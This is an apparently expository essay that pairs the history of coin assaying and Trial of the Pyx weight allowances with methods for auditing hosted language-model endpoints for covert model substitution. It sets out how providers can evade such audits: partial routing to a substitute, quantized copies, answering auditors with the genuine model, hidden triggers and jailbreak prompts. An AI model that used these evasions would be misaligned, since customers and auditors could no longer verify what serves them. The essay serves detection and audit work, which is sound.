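A plated coin needs little silver to cover that depth. The one in the table contains 1 gram of silver and 9 grams of copper. If it is 30 millimeters across, it is about 1.6 millimeters thick and has a surface of roughly 15.6 square centimeters. Spread evenly, the silver forms a layer about 60 micrometers thick. *Investigation of Contemporary Forgeries of Ancient Silver Coins* reports a thicker layer, about 100 micrometers, on a forged Roman denarius from around 82 BC. An XRF instrument could read such a coin as good silver throughout.

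If an assayer melts the plated coin, the silver and copper mix, and a sample of the melt has a fineness of about 0.1. If the assayer instead scraped a few milligrams off the surface, even a flawless titration would give the fineness of the plating.

Melting several coins together, as the jury does at the Pyx, gives only their average fineness. If one of 50 sterling coins is the plated one, the fineness of the ingot drops from 0.925 to 0.9085, which an assayer would notice. If one coin is instead debased to 0.900, the ingot comes out at 0.9245. That difference is within the error of the assay, so the test can miss a single slightly debased coin.

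Kraut and Stern suggest detecting plating without damaging the coin by comparing its density with the density its surface composition implies. If XRF indicates a sterling silver surface, the coin's density should be about 10.36. A measured density of 9.09 means the inside is made of something else.

### Gold over tungsten

This comparison fails if the core is as dense as the metal it replaces. Tungsten is almost exactly as dense as gold and far cheaper. A 10-gram piece of gold loses 0.518 grams in water, and a 10-gram piece of tungsten loses 0.519. A measurement error of half a percent is about twice that difference, and a thick layer of gold over the tungsten makes the difference even smaller.

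The two metals differ greatly in other ways, as figures from Silver Bullion, a Singapore dealer, show:

| Property | Gold | Tungsten |
|---|---|---|
| Density (g/cm³) | 19.30 | 19.25 |
| Speed of sound (m/s) | 3,240 | 5,220 |
| Electrical conductivity (MS/m) | 44.7 | 18.5 |

An ultrasound probe on top of a bar sends a pulse into the metal and times the echo from the bottom. The echo returns after about 6.2 microseconds in a gold bar 10 millimeters thick and after about 3.8 in a tungsten bar of the same thickness, because sound travels faster in tungsten. A piece of tungsten inside a gold bar can also produce its own echo, which arrives before the one from the bottom. LBMA's *Ultrasonic Probe and Display* notes that most London vaults installed such equipment in the early 2000s. Testers have found tungsten inserts in a few small bars, but never in the large bars that central banks keep.

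Conductivity meters can also tell the metals apart, but the instrument maker Helmut Fischer points out that the electrical field must reach the center of the piece. A shallow measurement has the same weakness as XRF. LBMA's *Detection of Fake 20 mark Kaiser Wilhelm Coins* recommends using a magnet because tungsten is weakly magnetic, but the pull is much weaker than that of steel, and Dong and Liu's magnet test did not single out their tungsten disc.

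Merchants have long tested coins by tapping them and listening to the ring, which depends on the metal's elasticity and density and on the coin's shape. Siwek, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Anomaly Detection for Bullion Coin Authentication Leveraging Acoustic Signature Analysis*, recorded a fake silver coin with a tungsten core that they could not tell from a real one by eye. Compared with the real coin's sound spectrum, some peaks had moved and others were missing. This was only one fake, and an easy one to detect, since tungsten is nearly twice as dense as silver and weighing the coin should have exposed it.

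The evidence that ringing can test gold is still mostly theoretical. Dong and Liu calculate that the wave speed derived from a coin's ring should be 2.1 times as high in tungsten as in gold. But when they tapped two discs of tungsten or a similar heavy material, they could not detect a clear ring from either. They think the method should reject a tungsten fake, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

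If the owner is willing to destroy the piece, melting it will show whether it has a tungsten core. Gold melts at 1,064°C and tungsten at about 3,400°C, so a tungsten core would still be solid after the gold had melted away.

### What a forger can match

A test can detect a fake coin only if it measures a property in which the fake differs from a genuine coin by more than the measurement error. A forger who knows the test will therefore try to match that property. The same applies to hosted models. At Prime Intellect, the intruder's substitute matched the original model in exam scores but not in refusals.

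Forgers were matching the density of gold long before they used tungsten. Around 1860, according to CoinWeek, the US Treasury learned of a method that replaced as much as half the gold in a ten-dollar coin with platinum. Pure platinum is too dense, at 21.45, but natural platinum contained impurities that brought its density closer to that of gold. British forgers apparently adjusted the density on purpose. The dealer Gold Sovereigns describes fakes dated 1861 to 1872 made of platinum mixed with copper and plated with gold. By the density formula, a core of roughly 84 percent platinum and 16 percent copper would match 22-carat gold, at about 17.6, so a buyer who weighed such a coin in water would not have detected the fake.

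Changing the coin's design does not always help either. Some Roman silver coins have notched edges, commonly explained as a way to deter plating by exposing the inside of the coin. However, NGC's *Plated Greek and Roman Coins* shows a plated forgery that also has notches.

Using several tests makes forgery harder because one cheap material has to match the genuine metal in all of them. Tungsten matches gold in density but not in conductivity or the speed of sound. Cost also limits forgers. The fake platinum sovereigns probably disappeared because platinum became too expensive, and Gold Sovereigns thinks they would now be worth more than the genuine coins.

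## Testing a model by the text it returns

An assayer who distrusts a coin's surface can melt the coin, but an auditor of a hosted model can only measure properties of the text it returns, such as the name the model gives itself, its exam score or how often it outputs a particular word.

### Asking the model its name

The crudest test is to ask the endpoint which model it is and count how often it gives the right name. This can expose a reseller who forwards requests to another developer's model and makes no effort to hide it.

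A model's stated name is weak evidence of which model is being served, just as a coin's inscription is weak evidence of how much silver it contains. A wrong name does not prove substitution. A model can reliably state its name only if the developer trained it to or the provider put the name in the system prompt, and models trained on other models' text sometimes give the wrong name. A right name is even weaker evidence, because a provider can add "You are Claude Opus 4.6" to any model's system prompt, and a quantized copy or a sibling from the same family may give the right name without that prompt. Cai and colleagues found that identity questions could not reliably separate models that differed only in size, version or quantization.

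The labels attached to replies have a similar weakness. The LessWrong forum post *the name is not the model* describes sending the same 100 harmful requests to gemini-3.1-pro-preview through two routes. Eleven graders judged the replies harmful for 57 percent of the requests on one route and 12 percent on the other. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 12 points, and the gap remained when both routes reported the same version string. This does not prove that the routes served different models, because they may have had the same weights but different filters or instructions. But a customer who relied on the version string would have expected the same behavior from both.

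### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers. The auditor runs it on the endpoint and on the reference model, then compares the share of questions each answers correctly. A large gap, like the one in the resellers' scores on medical questions, shows that customers are getting less than they paid for.

Small changes are much harder to see. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. If a model gets 80 percent of them right, the standard error of its score is

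√(0.8 × 0.2 / 198) ≈ 2.8 percentage points

and that of the difference between two such scores is about 4 points. A quantized copy that loses one point would go unnoticed. To detect a drop from 80 to 79 percent with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and a power of 95 percent, the auditor would need about 35,000 independent answers from each model.

Auditors often run benchmarks at a temperature of zero, which hides some changes completely. Gao, Liang and Guestrin point out in *Model Equality Testing* (2025) that such a test only checks whether the most likely token is the same at each step. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the endpoint's model gives it 0.6. At a temperature of zero, both choose it every time. At a temperature of 1, the endpoint's model chooses another token four times as often as the reference model does.

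A larger benchmark would not have helped at Prime Intellect, where the substitute scored as well as the original but refused far fewer requests.

### Fingerprints from fixed questions

A fingerprint is a set of replies distinctive enough to identify a model. *LLMmap* (2024), an early fingerprinting tool, sends a model eight questions chosen because different models answer them differently. A trained neural network converts the questions and replies into a list of numbers, and the tool picks the known model whose list is closest. In its developers' tests, it identified 42 model versions with more than 95 percent accuracy. Zhang and colleagues later used it on resellers.

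The tool's eight requests cost almost nothing, but its questions are fixed, so a provider can easily recognize them. The tool also reports the closest match among its reference models without calculating how often an endpoint serving the advertised model would be matched to the wrong one.

### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

Knowledge-boundary fingerprinting, a newer method described in *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), uses facts that a model only just knows. Very easy and very hard questions are both poor probes. Nearly every model gives the same boiling point for water, and a model asked about something too obscure guesses and may give a different answer each time. The method uses questions between these extremes, which one model always answers the same way but on which others often disagree. For example, GPT-5.4's stored answer for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane,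 a laboratory chemical, is 126°C.

The reference model's answer does not have to be correct. A mistake that it makes every time is useful because other models are less likely to make the same one. Such a mistake also makes cheating harder, since a provider that looked up the correct answer would return something different from the reference model.

In a test with four reference models, each repeated its own answers to these borderline questions 84 to 93 percent of the time. The other models gave the same answers 44 to 79 percent of the time. On common facts, the other models matched the reference models' answers 78 to 96 percent of the time, which makes the models hard to tell apart. On very obscure facts, the reference models repeated their own answers less than half the time.

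An audit has four steps:

1. **Finding questions.** The auditor asks the reference model to list specialist facts with numerical answers in 15 fields, including chemistry, biology and astronomy. Each fact becomes a sentence with a blank to fill in.
2. **Filtering.** The reference model answers each question several times, and the auditor keeps those on which its answers agree. Boiling points may differ by up to 3°C, for instance, while the release year of a programming language must match exactly. The auditor usually also drops questions that a small, cheap model answers in the same way.
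3. **Calibration.** The reference model answers the remaining questions once more. The auditor counts how many answers differ from the stored ones, and calculates an upper limit for the mismatch rate of an honest endpoint.
4. **Testing the endpoint.** The endpoint answers the same questions. The auditor flags it if it has more mismatches than the upper limit can plausibly explain.

If the reference model fails to match its stored answers on k of n questions, the upper limit p₀ is the rate at which k or fewer mismatches would occur only 1 percent of the time:

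P(X ≤ k) = 0.01, where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability p₀

The auditor then flags an endpoint with j mismatches if P(X ≥ j) is below 0.05.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had mismatches on about three of its 224 questions, or 1.3 percent. Calibration allows for a higher rate than this and sets p₀ at about 4.4 percent. An endpoint sold as this model fails if it has 16 or more mismatches, or about 7 percent. The calculation treats the questions as independent, but the auditor sends them in batches of ten, so one disturbance could affect a whole batch.

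### How well KBF works

Fang and colleagues tested 16 commercial endpoints from eight model families, using each as a reference for the others. In 155 pairs, the substitute was in the same price tier as the advertised model or a cheaper one, so a provider might profit from the switch. KBF detected all 155 substitutions and flagged none of the 16 endpoints that served the right model. In September 2026, they prepared new questions for 28 endpoints, including recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, and KBF again raised no false alarms. These 44 trials without a false alarm are still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6.6 percent.

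Fang and colleagues also ran KBF and several older methods on endpoints set up as a business might use them, with added instructions, retrieved documents and various temperatures.

| Method | Honest endpoints flagged | Substitutions detected |
|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| IRIS | 6 of 30 | 48 of 60 |
| LLMmap | 19 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| Model Equality Testing | 29 of 30 | 60 of 60 |

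KBF's inventors ran this comparison and had to adapt the other methods to it. The 29 alarms from Model Equality Testing are also not errors in the ordinary sense, because that method checks whether two endpoints produce the same distribution of replies, and an added instruction does change the distribution. KBF checks whether the endpoint still gives the same facts, which an instruction to act as a customer-support agent hardly affects.

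An audit is cheap. Sending the questions to GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model tested, cost about $0.67. Preparing the questions for six leading models cost $7.07 in total, and an auditor can reuse them until the reference model changes. In September, Fang and colleagues gave 11 of the original endpoints the questions from March. Ten still matched, but GLM-5 had changed, and its mismatch rate had risen from 4.2 to 16.5 percent. An auditor using the old record could have accused an honest GLM-5 reseller of serving a different model.

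KBF can also detect a provider that sends only some requests to a substitute. The auditor asks every question twice and compares the replies, batch by batch, with an earlier set from the reference model. In the easiest of eight simulated cases, this detected the substitution 95 percent of the time when 15 percent of requests went to the substitute. The hardest case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mixed with GLM-5, required 55 percent of requests to go to the substitute for the same detection rate. Fang and colleagues simulated the mixing with saved replies, so these figures do not account for changes that might occur during a live audit.

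### KBF on the open market

Fang and colleagues also audited resellers. They tested 28 endpoints at six platforms and flagged seven, two of which were close to the threshold. Six of these were sold as Claude models and one as GLM-4.7. None of the 13 endpoints sold as GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Gemini 3 Flash was flagged.

The strongest cases were at one platform, where 47.9 percent of the answers sold as Claude Opus 4.6 and 43.8 percent of those sold as Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to match. Another platform's Sonnet endpoint passed with a mismatch rate of 5.4 percent, which was about four times the reference model's rate but within the calculated allowance.

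Across the study's 11 platforms, KBF flagged 12 of 42 endpoints. Seven platforms offered Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The lower-priced endpoint failed on five of them, and the higher-priced endpoint failed on only one. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between resellers' prices and loss of accuracy, but they compared different services and models, whereas this comparison holds the platform and the advertised model constant. Fang and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, caution that a failed audit does not prove which model was running or what the seller intended.

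### What KBF misses

The method is weaker when a provider serves a better model than the one it sells. KBF missed 13 of 85 such upgrades, ten with GPT-4.1-nano as the advertised model. Only 109 questions for this small model passed the filters, and its own mismatch rate was high, so an endpoint would need about 24 mismatches, or 22 percent, to fail. The leading models mismatched on only 17 to 21 percent, because they could answer most of the questions that GPT-4.1-nano could. A customer may not mind getting a better model, but a researcher measuring GPT-4.1-nano would.

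Quantization is a bigger weakness for KBF. Fang and colleagues tested nine endpoints that served quantized copies of GLM-4.7 or DeepSeek-V3.2, some with only 4 bits per weight, and KBF flagged none of them. A more sensitive test, which compares the answers question by question, distinguished four of the nine from the reference. Quantization evidently leaves a model's factual recall nearly unchanged, including its errors.

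KBF would probably have missed the substitution at Prime Intellect too, though nobody has tested this. Removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily change its answers to questions about boiling points.

### Comparing whole distributions

Gao and colleagues look for any difference in how often the two models produce each possible reply. Their method, Model Equality Testing, collects replies to the same prompts from the reference model and the endpoint, then estimates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

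MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two independent replies from the reference model, y and y′ are two from the endpoint, and E is the average over all possible replies. The kernel k measures how similar two replies are. If both sources have the same distribution, replies from different sources are on average as similar as replies from the same source, so the distance is zero.

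Suppose that the only possible replies are A and B. The reference model gives them with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the endpoint with 0.5 and 0.5. Let the kernel be 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, so that each average is the chance of a match:

- Two reference replies match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.
- Two endpoint replies match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50.
- One of each matches with probability 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50.

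The distance is therefore

MMD² = 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08

Because an auditor sees only a limited number of replies, the measured distance between even two identical models will rarely be exactly zero. A permutation test shows how large a distance chance can produce. The auditor pools all the replies, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the distance, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of these random splits with a distance at least as large as the original. A p-value below 0.05 means that identical models would produce a distance that large less than 5% of the time.

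If ten replies from each model split 7 to 3 and 5 to 5, about 65 percent of shuffles would show a difference at least as large, so the auditor has no evidence of a change. If 100 replies from each split in the same proportions, 70 to 30 and 50 to 50, only about 0.6 percent of shuffles would, which is strong evidence of a change.

Exact matching fails with long replies because two replies of 50 tokens are hardly ever identical, even when they come from the same model, so all three averages are close to zero. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two replies have the same token, a measure based on the Hamming distance. Two replies that have the same token at 20 of their 50 positions count as fairly similar.

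Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this kernel compares how often each token occurs at each position, but not which tokens occur together. Suppose one model answers AA or BB with equal probability, and another answers AB or BA with equal probability. Both models produce A half the time at each position, so the measured distance between them is zero, although they never give the same reply.

### How much the distance test detects

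Gao and colleagues tested the method by having the model continue the openings of 25 Wikipedia passages. With ten replies per opening, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against quantized and watermarked models. (A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to the text to recognize it later.) More than half the time, the test also flagged a model that had been fine-tuned with one pass through 1,000 examples, even when those examples were computer code and the test used Wikipedia.

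That median comes from comparing tokens. Endpoints often return only finished text, so the auditor has to compare characters, which is harder. The table shows the power for an endpoint sold as Llama 3.1 8B, at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

| Model behind the endpoint | Power |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini or OLMo 7B, from other developers | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% |
| 4-bit copy of the right model | 100% |
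| Llama 3 8B | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% |
| Watermarked copy of the right model | 32% |
| 8-bit copy of the right model | 7% |

The test barely does better than chance against the 8-bit copy. Its perfect result against the 4-bit copy may be unusual, because Gao and colleagues found that this copy produced nonsense on some coding questions. A better 4-bit copy could be much harder to detect.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the method on 31 Llama endpoints at nine providers. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both a 32-bit and a 16-bit copy of the published weights. Eleven failed, including all four at Perplexity and three at Amazon. Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

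A provider could fail the test without running a different model. Perplexity's replies varied less than the reference model's. In one example, all three Perplexity continuations of a book reference gave the publisher as St. Martin's Press and the year as 1988, while the reference model varied both. This could happen if Perplexity ran the right model at a lower temperature than the 1 the auditors had requested. Still, Perplexity's replies for Llama 3 8B differed from the published model's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

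Passing the test also did not prove that an endpoint served identical weights. Together AI disclosed that it used quantization, yet all its endpoints passed, which is unsurprising if the test has so little power against 8-bit copies. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded Together AI and write that they shared no results with any provider before publication.

### Ranking each reply

The distance test needs several replies to each prompt, and a provider might notice the repetition. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt to the endpoint only once. The prompts come from real conversations with ChatGPT, so they look like ordinary traffic. The auditor makes up for the single reply by generating 100 replies to the same prompt on a trusted copy of the model.

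The trusted copy is also used to score every reply. At each step, it lists all the tokens in its vocabulary from most to least likely, and the auditor notes the position of the token that the reply contains. The score is the average logarithm of these positions. A reply of four tokens at positions 1, 1, 2 and 5 scores

(ln 1 + ln 1 + ln 2 + ln 5) / 4 ≈ 0.58

Replies with many unlikely tokens have higher scores.

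The auditor then ranks the endpoint's reply by score among the 100 reference replies. If 62 of them score lower and four score exactly the same, the auditor picks a rank at random between 0.62 and 0.66. If the endpoint serves the advertised model, its reply comes from the same distribution as the reference replies, so every rank from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the ranks should spread out evenly over many prompts. A model that chooses unlikely tokens more often will have too many ranks near 1.

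To measure how uneven the ranks are, the auditor sorts them from lowest to highest and calculates the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ( (2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎ )²

where n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th lowest rank. With four prompts, perfectly even ranks would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give ω² ≈ 0.02. Ranks of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give about 0.38, which looks suspicious but is below the usual threshold of about 0.46 for a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Four prompts are too few to justify an accusation, and Zhu and colleagues use 100.

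They compared this test with the distance test, allowing each test 100 requests to the endpoint. The table shows each test's average power over all substitution rates from 0 to 1. A test that flagged 5 percent of endpoints at random would score 0.05.

| What the substitute was | Rank test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|
| The right model with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |
| 4-bit Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.63 |
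| 4-bit Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4-bit Gemma 2 9B | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 8-bit Llama 3.2 3B | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 8-bit Mistral 7B | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 8-bit Gemma 2 9B | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Both tests easily detected a jailbreak prompt, an instruction meant to make a model ignore its safety training, even though the weights were unchanged. The rank test did better on the 4-bit copies, but neither test was reliable on the 8-bit ones.

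The rank test can also be unaffected by a trivial difference that triggers the distance test. At a Mistral endpoint run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the distance test raised an alarm every time, while the rank test did so 19 percent of the time. Zhu and colleagues found that the endpoint left out the space at the start of each reply. This shifted every character by one position, so almost none matched the reference. After they restored the space, the distance test's alarm rate fell to 21 percent.

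The rank test works only for open-weight models, because the auditor needs a local copy to score the replies. Zhu and colleagues have not tried it against a provider who knows the method and uses the genuine model to answer the prompts most likely to reveal the substitute.

### Quantized and mixed models

Cai and colleagues examined how well text-based tests work when a provider tries to avoid detection. Classifiers trained to recognize a model's writing style failed to distinguish quantized copies from the originals. Providers could also escape detection by sending only some requests to a substitute model, or by sending benchmark questions to the genuine one.

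The formula for the distance test shows why mixing is effective. At a substitution rate of ρ, every difference between the endpoint and the reference shrinks by a factor of ρ. The test squares these differences, so

MMD²(mixture) = ρ² × MMD²(full substitution)

In the example with replies A and B, sending only 20 percent of requests to the 50/50 model changes the endpoint's probabilities to 0.66 and 0.34. The squared distance falls from 0.08 to 0.0032, so the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many replies to compensate.

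A provider can combine the two tactics, for instance by sending half its requests to an 8-bit copy. It would save less money, but the tests above would have almost no chance of detecting the switch, since they can hardly detect the 8-bit copy even when it answers every request. A clean audit of a few hundred replies is therefore very weak evidence against this kind of substitution.

### Why the prompts matter

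An auditor can also fail by asking the wrong questions. *Trust from afar*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, measures how many queries it takes to detect fine-tuned, compressed and otherwise altered copies of GPT-2. Its main finding is that detection depends more on the choice of prompts than on the kind of modification. One simulated cheat could pass any test made up of repeated tokens, but a single challenge that mixed different kinds of prompts exposed it. Another copy had a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. It passed with every ordinary set of prompts, but one question designed to find triggers revealed it.

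GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so the query counts may not carry over to large models, but the Prime Intellect case suggests that the main point does. In a milder example from the 2024 audit of Llama endpoints, Amazon's Llama 3 8B passed on Wikipedia passages and coding problems but failed on general instructions.

For quantization, however, the prompts seem to matter less than the modification. When Zhu and colleagues switched from ordinary conversations to programming tasks, the rank test's average power to detect 4-bit Gemma fell from 0.39 to 0.14. But its power to detect 8-bit Gemma was about 0.05 whether the prompts were conversations, programming tasks or mathematics problems. Better prompts can expose a change that others miss, but only if the change noticeably affects the model's output on some prompts.

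### From easy to hard

The studies used different models and numbers of requests, so the order below is approximate. It assumes the auditor has a sound reference and does not know in advance what has changed.

| Change, from easiest to hardest to detect | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A model from a different family answers every request | KBF detected 143 of 143 cases |
| A hidden jailbreak prompt | The rank test's average power was 0.86 to 0.90 |
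| A sibling from the same family answers every request | KBF detected 12 of 12 cases at the same or a lower price tier; the distance test had a power of about 75 percent against the closest Llama siblings |
| A 4-bit copy | The rank test's average power was 0.39 to 0.64; KBF flagged none of the quantized copies |
| A different model answers a minority of requests | KBF reached 95 percent detection at substitution rates between 15 and 55 percent |
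| An 8-bit copy | The rank test's average power was 0.05 to 0.13 |
| A change limited to a few topics or a secret trigger | One well-chosen question can reveal it, but ordinary prompts may never do so |
| The genuine model answers the auditor and a substitute answers everyone else | No statistical test can rule this out, according to *Trust from afar* |

Collecting more replies helps with some hard cases but not others. An auditor who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger could send a million ordinary prompts without finding the backdoor. With an 8-bit copy, every reply may contain a little evidence, so a large enough sample should eventually reveal the difference. But a test that sensitive will also pick up small differences between honest servers.

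## The permitted deviation: the coinage remedy and honest differences in serving

Coins from the same mint vary slightly in weight, and two honest providers rarely run a model with exactly the same settings. A test that required a perfect match would therefore fail nearly everyone. Coinage law allows for this with the remedy, a permitted deviation from the standard. If the remedy is too narrow, honest mints fail the trial, but if it is too wide, a mint master can make every coin slightly light and keep the leftover metal.

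### How large the remedy is

The *Coinage Act 1971* allows separate remedies for weight and fineness. Its schedule, *Specifications of Coins*, gives the figures for the traditional gold coins, and royal proclamations give them for the others. The table uses the schedule, the Privy Council's *A Proclamation Determining the Specifications and Design for a New Series* (2025) for the quarter sovereign, and The Gazette's *A Proclamation Determining the Specifications and Designs for a New Series* (2023) for ordinary money.

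| Coin | Standard weight (g) | Remedy (g) | Remedy as a share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | 7.98805 | 0.01296 | 0.16% |
| Half sovereign | 3.99402 | 0.00972 | 0.24% |
| Quarter sovereign | 2 | 0.012 | 0.6% |
| One pound | 8.75 | 0.312 | 3.6% |
| Fifty pence | 8 | 0.336 | 4.2% |
| Two pounds | 12 | 0.504 | 4.2% |

A fifty-pence piece may deviate about 26 times as much as a sovereign, relative to its weight, presumably because only the sovereign's buyers pay for the metal. The remedy for the fineness of gold is two parts per thousand, so a sovereign with a standard of 916.66 may contain from 914.66 to 918.66 parts of gold per thousand.

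The remedy for gold has become smaller over the centuries, though accounts of the earliest figures conflict. *The Most Dangerous Equation* gives 1/400 (0.25 percent) for 1150. *The road to figuring out the mean* (Pavlyshyn, 2021) gives 40 grains per pound (about 0.7 percent) for 1279 and 12 grains per pound (0.21 percent) for 1848. The Coinage Act 1870 (Irish Statute Book) set the sovereign's remedy at 0.2 grains (0.01296 grams), and it is the same today. The half sovereign's remedy was 0.1 grains in 1870 and has since increased by 50 percent.

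### Why the limit for many coins was too wide

Stigler credits the early trials with three good statistical ideas. The officials drew a sample, allowed for variation, and weighed the coins together, perhaps 100 at a time, so that the scales introduced one error instead of a hundred. But they combined these ideas incorrectly, multiplying the allowance for one coin by the number of coins to get the allowance for the whole pile.

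That would be right if every coin erred in the same direction. But if the errors are independent, some coins are heavy and others light, and most of the error cancels. The typical error of the total then grows only as the square root of the number of coins. The mathematician Abraham de Moivre found this rule around 1730, nearly six centuries after Stigler's date for the first trials.

To see how much room the mistake left, suppose that the weight of a single coin varies with a standard deviation of σ, and that the remedy is 2σ. For 100 coins,

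limit on the total = 100 × 2σ = 200σ

typical random error of the total = √100 × σ = 10σ

An honest mint would almost never come near the limit. A dishonest one could aim 1.8σ too low with every coin and still pass about 98 percent of trials. Its 100 coins would together be 180σ too light on average, which is 20σ inside the limit, or two standard deviations of their total weight.

In general, a mint that wants this 98 percent chance can make each of n coins too light by

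2σ − 2σ/√n

| Coins weighed together | Safe shortfall per coin | Share of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 1.0σ | 50% |
| 25 | 1.6σ | 80% |
| 100 | 1.8σ | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1.98σ | 99% |

Under this rule, cheating becomes safer as the sample grows, which is the opposite of what normally happens. A limit of 2σ√n would have worked much better. For 100 coins, that limit is 20σ, and a mint that made each coin 0.4σ too light would fail 98 percent of the time.

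The choice of 2σ is an assumption. *Chi-squared from fundamentals and the Trial of the Pyx* (2024), from the statistics newsletter Entropic Thoughts, also puts the old limit for a single coin at about two standard deviations, but it cites no measurements. If the remedy was larger compared with σ, a dishonest master had even more room to cheat. For the modern sovereign, 1.8σ would be 0.0117 grams. Over a million coins, that is 11.7 kilograms of 22-carat gold, enough for about 1,460 more sovereigns.

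Current law still has the flaw. The Privy Council's proclamation measures the variation in a coin's weight as the average of a sample of up to one kilogram, and the law compares this average with the remedy for a single coin. A kilogram holds 125 sovereigns, so their total weight may be off by 125 × 0.01296, or 1.62 grams. Ireland's *Coinage Act, 1926* (Irish Statute Book, 1926) at least specified a sample size, with a remedy for half-crowns of one part in 180 "applicable to tests of 1,000 pieces in bulk". This was still very generous, because it would equal two standard deviations of the total only if the weights of single half-crowns had a standard deviation of almost 9 percent.

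Weighing a few coins individually closes much of the gap. A coin from a mint that aims 1.8σ low has a 42 percent chance of falling outside the remedy, so three such coins would all pass only about 19 percent of the time. *Trial of the Pyx 2013* (2013) reports that the jury weighed three coins of most gold types individually, and all passed.

### Whether mint masters took advantage

Stigler writes that "a limited amount of evidence" suggests that masters gradually learned how light they could safely make their coins. He adds that the English accused the French of this, and he suspects the French thought the same of the English.

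A document from a quarrel at the Elizabethan Mint shows that the Mint's officers saw the remedy as income. *A brief Discourse shewinge the causes of the Contrauersies*, which the Newton Project dates to late 1575, describes how the warden and the master both bid for the master's post. The warden offered to pay the queen a fixed sum for each pound of metal coined if he could keep "the whole remedies". The writer mentions the offer to embarrass the warden, so the account may not be fair. Still, such an offer makes sense only if a master could expect to make coins below the standard on average, because random errors alone would have cost him as much on heavy coins as they saved him on light ones.

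Three years later, in December 1578, the Crown itself authorized lighter coins. According to Treasure Realm, it allowed the master, John Lonison, to make £36 1s 10½d from a pound of gold instead of £36, and to use slightly less pure gold. Each change was worth about 0.26 percent. The Crown restored the old standard in 1582–83. The episode shows that the Crown considered a quarter of a percent large enough to justify a royal commission, but it doesn't prove that anyone had secretly used the remedy, because the standard was changed openly.

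Royal Mint data from 1848 don't settle the matter. They classify 10,000 sovereigns from ten bags by how far each coin was from its standard weight, with a remedy of 0.256 grains. Somebody had chosen four of the bags because they were near the standard, three because they were below it and three because they were above it, so their average is weak evidence of what the Mint normally produced.

Later trials give no sign of cheating. A jury under the 1870 act weighed 97 sovereigns and 29 half sovereigns one by one, and reported in The Gazette that the variation on the whole was nil. The remedies for these coins added up to 22.3 grains, so a master who made each coin light by 90 percent of its remedy would have been about 20 grains short. In 2013 the jury weighed two lots of fifty-pence coins, each lot up to a kilogram, and found them 0.29 and 0.69 grams too heavy. Today's remedy would allow an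 error of 42 grams for 125 such coins. Even a limit that grew with the square root of the number of coins, with σ at half the remedy, would allow 3.8 grams, so the Mint could have passed a much stricter test.

### When all the coins err together

The square-root rule can be unfair to an honest mint because it assumes the errors are independent. If a mint cuts a thousand coins from a strip of metal that is slightly too thin, they will all be light, and weighing more of them will not cancel the error. The 1848 bags may have had such shared errors, since whole bags apparently counted as light or heavy.

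According to the 2013 verdict, the jury weighed six silver coins of about a kilogram each, and all six were between 7.79 and 8.17 grams too light. Random variation between the coins was evidently a few tenths of a gram, while the error they shared was about 8 grams. All six were within the remedy and passed. Nothing in the verdict suggests that the Mint did this on purpose, but a mint trying to save silver would produce the same pattern.

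A better limit for the total weight of n coins would therefore have two parts:

nβ + 2σ√n

where β is the shared error per coin that the law is willing to forgive. The second part covers chance and becomes less important as the sample grows. The first part does not, and a dishonest mint can always take β from every coin. No amount of sampling prevents this, so whoever sets β is deciding how much a mint may take. This formula is an inference from Stigler's criticism and not a rule that any coinage law uses.

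### How honest providers differ

Hosted models also have both kinds of error. Replies vary at random, and the auditor can reduce the effect of this variation by collecting more of them. But a provider's settings affect all its replies in the same way, so collecting more doesn't reduce that error.

Providers choose a temperature and the precision of the weights, and may exclude unlikely tokens. To reduce repetition, some apply a presence penalty, which lowers the score of every token already in the reply, or a similar repetition penalty. Others put their own instructions before the customer's prompt. Providers often don't document these choices.

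Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, turn this into a definition of honesty. They write C for the set of permitted configurations. An endpoint is honest if at least one configuration c in C exists for which

P_actual(y | x) = P_c(y | x)

where P_c is the probability that the advertised model gives the reply y to the prompt x under configuration c. The auditor no longer asks whether the endpoint matches one reference, but whether it matches any permitted version of it. The set C is the counterpart of the remedy.

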